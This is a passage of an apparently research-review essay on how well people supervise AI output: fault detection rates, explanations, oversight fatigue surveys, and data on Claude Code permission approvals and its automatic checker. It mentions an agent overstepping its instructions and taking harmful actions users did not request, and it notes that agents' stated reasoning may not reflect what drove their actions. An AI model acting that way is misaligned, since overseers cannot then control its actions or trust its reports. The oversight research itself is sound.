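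In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to check eight answers from an agent that searches the web. Half the answers were wrong. Participants saw the agent's usual record of its steps for some answers and a redesigned display for others.

| Experiment | Share of items with a fault | Faults caught | Comparison |
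|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists | 12 of 50 | 20% (least experienced) to 46% (most experienced) | 80% to 82% rated correctly when the suggestion was right |
| Kaufman and Murali, 86 programmers | Half | 49% | 74% of correct assertions accepted |
| *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 programmers | One third silent, one third obvious | 39% of silent faults found and repaired | The same people usually spotted the obvious faults |
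| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 employees | Half | 54% | 54% with the redesigned display |

The signal detection formulas can show whether checkers fail to see faults or are reluctant to report them. Kaufman and Murali's programmers rejected 49 percent of the wrong assertions and 26 percent of the correct ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 and a criterion (c) of about 0.3. They were poor at telling wrong assertions from correct ones, and leaned towards accepting. They were about equally confident in their judgements of both kinds, at roughly 4 out of 5.

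Most people who missed a silent fault had made some effort to check the code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people did some checking beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 silent-fault tasks. In 23 of these, the checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35, people produced evidence of the fault, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant. A programmer could expose the billing fault, for example, by entering a charge and an equal refund and noticing that the balance was not zero. An employer who recorded only whether people ran extra tests would have judged almost all of them diligent.

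People who missed a fault were usually confident that the code was right, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. The time spent on a task was a better guide to whether the fault had been recognised. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though some of the extra time presumably went into repairs.

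Expertise in the subject helped more than experience with the tool. In a small comparison, seven advanced programmers repaired 57 percent of silent faults, while six beginners repaired 17 percent. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely used them. The most experienced radiologists also did best when the suggestion was wrong, but they still erred in more than half of such cases, either by following the suggestion or by making another mistake.

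Dratsch's figures cannot show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because correct suggestions raised the score used for comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that also measured their performance without AI. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. According to the same review, people also defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. If so, verification load and automation bias reinforce each other, because the officer is most likely to accept unchecked the reports that take the most work to check.

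People who notice a fault may still fail to correct it. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people used an agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find a child's price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example through hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent. But their attention narrowed to the agent's path, and they noticed less of the rest of the page. A supervisor may therefore catch a wrong click but miss a better option that the agent never considered.

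### Bias on one item and decline over a session

Most of these misses could have happened on the first item of the day, because automation bias can affect even a single judgement. Few experiments on AI output have also looked for a vigilance decrement. Kaufman and Murali limited their experiment to ten items, a number the compliance officer would reach at about ten o'clock, because people in a pilot study began to lose attention after the tenth. This limit made the individual judgements more reliable but left out the period in which performance might have declined.

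In one experiment that did examine time on task, *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), people read pairs of texts and chose the one that seemed human. They were as accurate in the last third of a session as in the first. But they were judging style, often within seconds, and did not have to trace a claim to its source.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, performance even improved. People repaired 28 percent of silent faults in the first three tasks and 51 percent in the last three. Between the two rounds they saw their results and learned that code could pass the test and still be wrong. They did not check more often afterwards, but more of their checks addressed what the program was supposed to do. Their physiological arousal declined over the session but their checking did not get worse, so any fatigue was too weak to cancel what they had learned.

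The same experiment provides more tentative evidence about how long people stay careful after seeing an obvious fault. They repaired 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that seeing the agent fail makes people more careful for a short time. But people who had not yet encountered an obvious fault in the round repaired about 39 percent of silent ones, so if the extra care had merely worn off, the rate should have fallen to about that level, not to 9 percent. Perhaps the correct task reassured people too much, but the 11 cases came from only six people, so chance is at least as likely an explanation.

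People can also come to believe that a system is becoming more accurate when it is not. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports this effect in two experiments that lasted 19 and 24 minutes on average. If the officer forms the same impression of the reports, checking may slacken by noon even without fatigue.

### Whether better AI makes worse checkers

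*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) made an influential early case that people put in less effort when the AI is better. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI assessed applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They also spent less time on the applications and were more likely to just select the candidate the AI recommended. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect, whereas experience gave Dratsch's radiologists some protection. The explanation resembles Bastani and Cachon's contracting paradox, in that a person gains less from making an effort when the AI is better.

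Even if better AI does make people less careful, the final work does not necessarily get worse. The share of faults that get past the checker is:

faults that get through = p × m

where p is the share of items with a fault and m is the share of those faults that the checker misses. Suppose an AI errs on 10 percent of reports and the officer misses a fifth of the errors, so 2 percent of reports go out wrong. If a better AI errs on 5 percent and the officer relaxes and misses three fifths, 3 percent go out wrong. Here the better AI leads to a worse result.

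If a better AI makes half as many errors, it cannot leave more of them in the final work when checkers already miss most of the worse AI's errors. Suppose the worse AI errs in 10 percent of cases and the better one in 5 percent. An officer who misses three fifths of the worse AI's errors lets through 6 percent, while the better AI would let through at most 5 percent even if the officer never looked. People in *Looks Fine to Me* left 61 percent of silent faults unrepaired, so an agent with half as many such faults would have left fewer in the final code with no checking at all. This assumes that checkers never spoil a correct answer and that the better AI's remaining faults do no more harm than the worse AI's faults. Dell'Acqua's result is therefore most likely to recur where people are good at catching mistakes and the AI improves only slightly.

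How well people catch an AI's errors may depend on how it presents its help as well as how often it is right. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments in which people came to rely more on AI that gave direct answers than on AI that helped them think the problem through. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so readers can't judge how large the effect was.

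Some people keep using their own judgment when they have a capable AI. In the 2024 trial with 50 physicians, doctors with the language model scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had it would probably have done better by copying its answers, so they relied on it too little.

Checkers also did well in a cardiology trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. General cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 percent of the model's responses. They usually caught the model's fabrications, and doctors working with the model made fewer errors overall. The 6.5 percent figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it leaves out any fabrications they missed. Many of the reported ones were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. The trial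 still shows that specialists can supervise a fairly reliable model effectively when they examine each answer closely.

### Explanations and reasoning traces

An explanation should make checking easier if it leads the checker to the relevant evidence, but it can also just make the answer more convincing. Kaufman and Murali tested this by adding comments to some of the assertions. Some comments were accurate, while others overstated, understated or misidentified what the assertion checked.

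On average, the comments did not improve the programmers' accuracy. Poor comments reduced the odds of a correct judgement by 42 percent compared with accurate ones. A programmer who would be right 65 percent of the time with accurate comments would be right about 52 percent of the time with poor ones. Yet programmers were more confident with poor comments (4.25 out of 5) than with none (3.99). This supports part of Hallsworth's argument about a little supervisor inside the machine, which is that an explanation can reassure people even when it is wrong.

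Agents produce longer explanations, called traces, which list their steps and reasons. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's first study found traces repetitive and hard to return to after a break. In a second study, 12 people checked answers with three kinds of summary. They caught 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a list of requirements and assumptions. They spent about nine minutes on each wrong answer with the list, seven with the flowchart, and five with the text. Each format came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

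People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A plan to visit the museum's website, find the prices and add them up is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the agent read the right price. The flowchart may have done worst because it drew attention to the plan.

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared a display that combined the list and the full trace with the trace alone. The averages they published imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. People recognised wrong answers about 40 seconds faster with the combined display, but when they missed one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the trace alone. The combined display put a green tick next to a requirement if the agent's trace indicated that the agent had met it, even when the trace was wrong.

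*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggested diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased answers removed much of that benefit, and step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

Spatola cites a Stanford analysis suggesting that explanations work only when using them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to look closely. This agrees with the earlier formula, c / p, for the bonus that makes checking worthwhile. An explanation that links to the relevant transaction lowers c, the cost of a check. One that merely sounds plausible leaves c unchanged but makes the officer believe that p, the chance of a fault, is lower, so the officer has less reason to check even though the reports are no better.

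Long explanations can also make checking more work. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, conclude from earlier research that detailed explanations can overload people and lead them to take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's stated reasoning does not always reflect what determined its actions, so the effort of reading it may be wasted. An officer who reads three pages of reasoning may learn what a good investigation would look like but not whether the AI carried one out.

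### Short sessions and frequent faults

These experiments were much shorter than a working day. Kaufman and Murali's took 45 to 60 minutes, and each of Grunde-McLaughlin's took about an hour. The METR trials covered many hours of real work, but they measured how long tasks took rather than how many AI errors developers missed. None of this evidence can establish whether people check less carefully after reviewing many reports.

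Faults were also far more common than they would be in the output of a reliable system. They affected about a quarter of the mammogram suggestions, half of the assertions and two thirds of the coding tasks. Even in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), which varied the error rate, the lowest rate was one in ten. Because of the prevalence effect, people may catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rare. But one programmer in *Looks Fine to Me* admitted to making less effort because the tasks seemed unimportant, so people might be more careful in a real job.

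Experiments with realistic fault rates would have to be very large. If one report in 200 is faulty and each check takes six minutes, 50 people working for eight hours would check 4,000 reports and encounter about 20 faults. If they caught eight of ten in the morning and five of ten in the afternoon, the drop would worry an employer but could easily be due to chance. If one report in ten were faulty, there would be 400 faults to count, but people would find one about every hour and so would know to expect them.

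Few experiments measure both how hard people work and how well they pay attention. White's students provided workload ratings and response times, but the experiment did not test whether they caught faults in the chatbot's answers. Fan's index links checking to fatigue, but only within one session of three tasks. *Looks Fine to Me* comes closest. It collected workload questionnaires, eye tracking, heart and breathing measurements and a count of missed faults from the same 36 people. Neither the eye tracking nor the heart and breathing measurements reliably distinguished the faults people repaired from those they missed. Participants in all these experiments had something to check throughout, so nobody went from a morning of heavy checking to an afternoon of watching a system that needed almost no response.

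## Surveys and interviews with people who supervise AI at work

People who check AI output every day can describe how exhausting the work becomes over weeks and months, which the short experiments could not measure. Hallsworth's evidence of overload came largely from a 2026 survey that introduced the popular term "AI brain fry" for this exhaustion.

### The brain fry survey

Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large US companies. Most of the team worked for Boston Consulting Group, and one was at the University of California, Riverside. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14 percent of those who used AI said they had experienced brain fry. The researchers defined it as mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" beyond a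 person's cognitive capacity. People described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions.

The question asked whether people had "ever" felt this way, so someone who had one bad afternoon counts the same as someone who goes home exhausted every day. It also combined using AI with overseeing it, and asked people to identify the cause of their fatigue, which they may not know. Axios quotes a finance director who went back and forth with an AI over ideas and data until they could not tell whether the result made sense. That work is exhausting, but it is closer to writing than to checking finished reports.

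*'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) also reports that survey respondents whose AI work required more oversight put in 14 percent more mental effort and had 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload. These differences are modest. If other workers rated their fatigue at 3 out of 5, for example, a 12 percent increase would bring it to about 3.4.

Brain fry was also associated with mistakes and plans to quit. UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* (2026) reports increases of 11 percent in minor errors, 39 percent in major errors and 33 percent in decision fatigue. Rogelberg reports that 34 percent of those with brain fry intended to leave their company, compared with 25 percent of the others. Even if everyone in the survey used AI, only about 208 people reported brain fry, so the true gap in plans to quit could plausibly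 be anywhere from 2 to 16 percentage points. The error figures are even less reliable if they are self-reported, because people cannot report mistakes they didn't notice.

A single survey cannot establish that oversight caused the fatigue. Tired people may find the same amount of checking more burdensome, and long hours could lead to both more fatigue and more AI output to check. The finding about the number of tools has the same problem. People reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools, and much lower productivity with four or more. Adding a fourth tool may reduce productivity, but people may also add a fourth because the first three do not work well. Self-reported productivity is also a poor measure. The developers in METR's study believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

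Brain fry was most common in marketing, at 26 percent, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*. The rate was 19 percent in human resources, 18 percent in software development and about 9 percent among managers. Programmers were less affected than marketers, perhaps because code, unlike a marketing campaign, can be tested automatically. Some of these groups were probably small, though.

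Gabriella Kellerman, one of the researchers, told UNLEASH that brain fry differs from burnout, which involves emotional and physical exhaustion. AI often reduced burnout by relieving some of the strains of office work, and Axios reports a benefit when AI replaces routine or repetitive tasks. An employer who monitors only burnout could therefore conclude that staff are coping well with AI when many are mentally exhausted.

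### How much of the burden is checking

A larger survey came from Glean, a company that sells workplace AI. Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *The Work AI Index 2026*, questioned 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. They call the labour of making AI usable "botsitting", and estimate that it takes 6.4 hours a week. They also give each part of it an "exhaustion multiplier", which is higher for more tiring tasks:

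| Task | Hours a week | Exhaustion multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI background information | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Supervising its output | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Debugging | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Other, such as cleaning up and switching tools | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Supervising output, the closest match to verification load, takes about 26 minutes of an average working day. The compliance officer spends four hours a day on it. Some people therefore check far more than the average, but the average still suggests that headlines about 6.4 hours of "botsitting" overstate how much checking most people do. Debugging was the most tiring task. If repairing bad output is harder than reading output that may be fine, better AI could relieve much of the exhaustion even if people still had to check everything.

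Hinds and colleagues also describe a cycle in which tired workers cut corners and so create more work for others. Of the people who felt worn out by AI, 95 percent admitted to at least one form of what the researchers call "botshitting", compared with 55 percent of the rest. The category includes using tools the employer has not approved and blaming AI for one's own mistakes. It is therefore too broad to test Hallsworth's stronger claim, that exhaustion makes supervisors stop caring about errors, although the difference seems to support it.

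Among all AI users, 41 percent said they sometimes delivered AI-generated work they could not explain, and 12 percent said they passed on output they believed was wrong. The first figure was 24 percent among light users and 54 percent among heavy users. This gap could arise even if heavy users were just as careful, because they handle more documents. If people have a 1 percent chance of sending any given document without understanding it, 24 percent will have done so at least once after 27 documents, and 54 percent after 77, about three times as many.

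The report also argues that more capable tools make people more careless. It cites the 92 percent of Claude users and 71 percent of ChatGPT users who admitted to cutting corners in these ways at least monthly, and notes that these two tools had the biggest reported productivity gains. But more ChatGPT users (67 percent) than Claude users (59 percent) reported such gains, so the argument predicts more corner-cutting among ChatGPT users, the opposite of what the survey found. People also choose their tools, and those who choose Claude may do different work.

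More checking is not necessarily a bad sign. People who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40 percent of their AI time on botsitting, while those who had gained least spent 33 percent. Hinds and colleagues blame much of the burden on AI tools that lack information about the company, a problem that Glean's products are meant to solve. They acknowledge that their sample has a larger share of senior people, technology workers and AI users than the general workforce.

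An article about "AI stewardship", which press coverage in January 2026 also presented as new research, is better read as expert opinion than as a survey of stewards. Lara Shemtob of Imperial College London wrote it with Kaveh Asanati and Microsoft's Advait Sarkar for the journal *Occupational Medicine*. In *Working Well with AI*, Shemtob calls it an editorial. Management-Issues' *Human-AI interaction* (2026) quotes its main recommendation, that employers should measure the demands of supervising AI and make them part of the job so that they don't become a hidden workload. British Safety Council's *AI is changing what is expected of humans at work* reports the editorial's warning that people who no longer do routine tasks may become less able to deal with emergencies.

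The idea of stewardship comes from an earlier study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. In Shemtob's summary, AI shifted people's effort from gathering information to verifying it. Workers who trusted AI more thought less critically about its output, and those who trusted their own expertise thought more critically. A compliance officer is therefore most likely to accept a faulty report in an area where the AI seems expert and the officer feels inexperienced.

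### What people do when there is too much to check

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on knowing exactly how the code worked, but most of the others described shortcuts in checking the code.

Some developers judged the agent's work by its plan and assumed that it had carried the plan out. Others relied on test results, which are easier to read than code but would have missed every silent fault in *Looks Fine to Me*. Developers also skimmed summaries, or trusted the agent when they knew too little to judge its work. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, had released a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".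 Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement is reassuring only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

Developers gave concrete reasons why checking was so much work. One wanted to make a tiny change, such as a different font size, and spent a long time working out how the agent's code was organised. Another compared reading such code to reading someone else's handwriting. They also had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else as well. If reading the code takes t minutes and a share q of all versions need another fix, the average reading time is:

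total reading time = t / (1 − q)

Developers read the code twice on average when half of all versions need another fix, and four times when three quarters do. An agent that usually succeeds at the first attempt therefore saves them a lot of reading.

The 17 developers studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched agents at work. The researchers think this was because the developers had broken their projects into small tasks that finished quickly. The developers instead put effort into supervision beforehand, by writing instructions, forbidding certain actions or agreeing on a plan. The study therefore doesn't show how people supervise an agent that works for hours. The sample is also narrow, since 12 of the developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers.

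Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, studied scientists who had much more reason to look closely. A team at a computational biology laboratory was testing how well agents handled ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by calculating each fly's average speed and then averaging across the group. The agent's answer was close enough to the correct one to pass. The team discovered only by examining its steps that it had used a single fly, whose speed happened to be close to the average, to represent the whole group.

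An officer who checked only the recommendation at the end of each report would miss the same kind of fault. An AI might correctly recommend closing an account after looking at one month of transactions instead of twelve. The recommendation does no harm this time, but the same shortcut could lead the AI to clear a guilty customer in the next report.

The lead researcher, Ryo, had a quicker way to check another task, in which the agent had to identify when a fly's leg was on the ground. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so a graph of the two should show them moving in opposite directions, and a glance at it could reveal a serious error. But some programming languages count from zero and others from one. An agent that confused the two could attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the graph would still look plausible.

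Checking every step is rarely practical. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. They also argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent, but they did not measure this in their fieldwork. The scientists they observed were testing agents and expected them to fail. Passi also co-wrote the interview study with Dhanorkar, so the two works are not independent.

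Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them about working with its AI model, Claude. They used Claude in 59 percent of their work on average, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20 percent of their work to it. Some spent much longer on tasks with Claude than without it, because they had to clean up its code or understand code they had not written. One person estimated that their job had shifted by more than 70 percent towards reviewing and revising code.

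The company has an interest in favourable results, and the answers were not anonymous. Even so, staff described drawbacks. Several worried about losing the coding skills they needed to supervise Claude, much as Bainbridge had worried about plant operators. Some did tasks by hand to stay in practice.

### Whether routine tasks provide rest

Some of the exhaustion may come from losing easy tasks to AI. Copying account numbers into a form requires little thought, so it gives an officer regular breaks between difficult decisions. If AI takes over the copying, only the decisions are left. Julie Bedard, who led the brain fry research, told Rogelberg that people were getting much more done but felt there were "too many decisions to make".

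Suppose the officer used to spend four hours a morning writing reports without AI, and 40 percent of that time went on judgement. That is 96 minutes, spread out between easier tasks. If AI does the routine part and the officer fills the morning with more reports, all 240 minutes require judgement, two and a half times as much as before. But if the number of reports stays the same, the officer finishes after 96 minutes and has over two hours to recover. Whether people lose their rest therefore depends on how much of the time AI saves is filled with more work.

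More work often seems to fill the time AI saves. Anthropic's staff reported spending somewhat less time on most kinds of task but producing considerably more, and said that 27 percent of their work with Claude would not have been done otherwise. Rogelberg describes an eight-month study of a 200-person technology company by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. AI increased people's workload, which led to more burnout, and people had less separation between work and the rest of their lives. Shemtob (2026), in *Workforce health, productivity and AI*, takes the study's interim findings as a sign that AI can increase the risk of work-related stress.

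None of this separates the effect of losing easy tasks from the effect of having more work overall. Some evidence also suggests that routine work is not restful. BCG's researchers associate handing over repetitive tasks with less strain, and Grier's students found 50 minutes of simple, repetitive inspection exhausting. A few minutes of copying between decisions may still be a welcome change, even if an hour of it is tedious. To test the two explanations, an employer could give two groups of officers the same number of decisions, with one group doing routine tasks in between and the other deciding extra cases, and compare their accuracy at the end of the morning. A third group that took breaks instead would show whether routine tasks are any substitute for rest.

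### Boredom and lost meaning

These surveys and interviews cover work that demands too little of people much less thoroughly than work that demands too much. The closest evidence is about the loss of meaningful work. In Hinds and colleagues' survey, 51 percent of workers said AI had taken over meaningful work they would have preferred to keep, as did 62 percent of heavy users. One of Anthropic's engineers said that "spending your day prompting Claude is not very fun or fulfilling". Another, who had been programming for 25 years, called the change the end of an era.

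An engineer who misses writing code may still be busy reviewing it all day, so losing meaningful work is different from having too little to do. Other engineers did not mind the change. One had expected to feel "scared or bored" by now but was excited to be able to do more. People also tended to give Claude the tasks that bored them, so AI can make a job less boring overall even if supervising it is dull. There is little direct evidence of resentment either. Hinds and colleagues say that workers become resentful when nobody recognises the work of making AI usable, but that would be resentment of too much work, not of having nothing to do except sign.

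Surveys may miss boredom partly because of what they ask. BCG's definition of brain fry specifies "excessive" use beyond a person's capacity, so someone whose mind wanders while watching a screen where little happens should answer no. Researchers also tend to recruit enthusiastic users. Dhanorkar and colleagues chose people who used agents at least weekly, and most used them every day. A compliance officer who watches an automated payments system all afternoon might not think of that as using AI.

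Bored people may also keep quiet because it is risky to admit that a job involves almost no work when employers are looking for jobs to automate. In Glean's survey, 32 percent said they hid their use of AI, and the report quotes a Reddit user who had won an employee award while spending most of the day "pretending to be busy". Such a person might tell a researcher that they have a heavy workload. Others may not notice their own inattention, though it might show in logs of their approvals.

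### Following one person through a day

Testing Hallsworth's claim that both burdens affect the same person on the same day requires more than overall percentages or averages. If 14 percent of supervisors say they are exhausted and 14 percent say they are bored, these could be the same people or two groups with different jobs. Even if they are the same people, they might have been exhausted in March and bored in June. Averages also don't show how workload changes within a day. An officer whose workload is 9 out of 10 in the morning and 1 in the afternoon has the same average as a colleague whose workload is 5 all day.

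BCG, Glean and Anthropic each surveyed people at one point in time. Hinds and colleagues plan to follow workers for longer, but surveys months apart would still miss changes between morning and afternoon. Researchers who observe people at work may see only a small part of the day. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, each developer brought a task to a 40-minute session.

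A better method would be to contact supervisors at several random times each day and ask what they are doing, how hard it is and whether their mind is on it. With 100 supervisors, six prompts a day and ten working days, researchers would have up to 6,000 responses. They could then see how often a person has an exhausting morning followed by an inattentive afternoon, and whether that person's afternoons are worse after exhausting mornings than after light ones. If they also planted errors at the same times, they could check whether people who say they are tired or distracted miss more of them. The prompts could make a quiet afternoon less monotonous, as the questionnaires may have done in Zhang and Ma's driving simulator, so some supervisors would need to receive the planted errors without prompts.

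## Usage records and accident investigations

A program that needs a person's approval can log every decision without interrupting anyone, so usage records show how supervisors behave when no researcher is asking them questions.

### Approving an agent's actions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission first by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests and that so many requests lead to approval fatigue. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed for tasks.

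Anthropic takes these figures as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. That may be true, but an approval rate cannot establish it. If 95 percent of requests are sound, a perfect checker approves 95 percent. In general:

approval rate = (1 − p) × (1 − F) + p × m

where p is the share of requests that contain a fault, F is the share of sound requests the supervisor refuses, and m is the share of faulty requests the supervisor misses. Very different supervisors can all approve 97 percent:

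| Supervisor | Faulty requests | Faults caught | Sound requests refused | Faults approved per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Refuses requests at random | 3% | 3% | 3% | 29 |
| Catches everything but is overcautious | 0.5% | 100% | 2.5% | 0 |
| Misses most faults of a poor agent | 10% | 30% | 0% | 70 |

The rise from 93 to 97 percent is equally ambiguous, because users may have become careless or Claude may have made fewer bad requests. The figures also leave out commands that people no longer see. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. If people exempt mainly routine commands, the remaining requests are riskier than average and a 97 percent approval rate is more worrying. But the people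 who still see every request may be the most careful.

The comparison with plans has a similar weakness. People can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, but they have few reasons to refuse a command that lists the files in a folder.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. Developers commonly train models on people's responses, so an approval given without thought could count as a sign that the agent did well.

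### Testing supervisors with a known fault

Somebody has to know which requests were faulty to separate trust from neglect. An employer could audit a sample of approvals afterwards, but this takes a lot of work when faults are rare. If an auditor finds no faults in n approvals, the true share of faulty ones could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 200 therefore takes 600 clean approvals. At six minutes each, that is 60 hours of auditing, and the auditor has to be better at finding faults than the supervisor was.

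Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic showed them a permission request containing a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

This is much better evidence of neglect than the approval rate, because every one of these requests deserved a refusal. It also allows a rough estimate of why people approved them. If the testers refused about 3 percent of safe requests, the rate at which ordinary users refuse all requests, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8 and their criterion (c) about 1.5. Kaufman and Murali's programmers had a similar sensitivity, 0.6, but a criterion of only 0.3. The testers would then have been about as poor as the programmers at recognising a fault, but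 far more reluctant to act on a suspicion. The testers also risked little because the code was not theirs, and a programmer might check more carefully if a command could delete a month of their own work.

The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This is rare evidence of a decline over a session, but the cause is unclear. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have approved quickly from the start. If individual testers did get worse, they may have been tired, or they may have concluded from 50 safe requests that dangerous ones were rare, as in the prevalence effect.

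Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic checker, a separate AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead. The checker blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent, and its success rate did not fall in longer sessions. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the checker missed, so using both would have raised the total from 937 to 943. At their average rate, the testers would have caught about 16. Some of the missed commands probably looked less dangerous to people too, in which case human review adds least for the kinds of commands that the checker is most likely to miss.

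The company had a commercial interest in this result because it was about to make automatic checking the default. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that constant approval requests do not make people behave safely, but pointed out that the checker still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through. An earlier version had missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude overstepped its instructions. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that the checker was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

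Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those approved manually contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those checked automatically. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. The difference could also arise if the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than the other.

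### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. People who stop approving each request move from level five to about level seven on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and now have to notice for themselves when something goes wrong.

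Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now do so by letting it work and stepping in when necessary.

The increase shows that many of them were still watching at least some of the time. But people who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing the next one, so they have less need to interrupt, and some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. People also interrupt for reasons other than faults. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical information or corrections, 17 percent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent came because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

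The comparison also has a selection problem. People who distrust an agent are less likely to use it 750 times, so the most experienced users may have been more trusting from their first session. Following the same people over time would show whether they changed.

A lack of interruptions is even harder to interpret. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, short enough for a user to watch easily from start to finish, but in January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. A log of such a turn records that nobody intervened, but not whether the user was watching. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because Claude needed less help.

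Records from other companies' software that runs on Claude suggest that people supervise complex work less closely. Humans had some involvement in 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If so, people give up detailed checking partly because there is too much to check, and they may end up monitoring the system without having planned to.

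### More output than anyone can read

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, was published in October 2026. It reports that by August, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. It describes human attention as the bottleneck and reports that employees responded with "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor agents. Meta-work rose from 10 to 22 percent of interactive sessions, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Meta-work also includes writing instructions for agents and automating their supervision, so the 22 percent does not measure how much time people spend checking.

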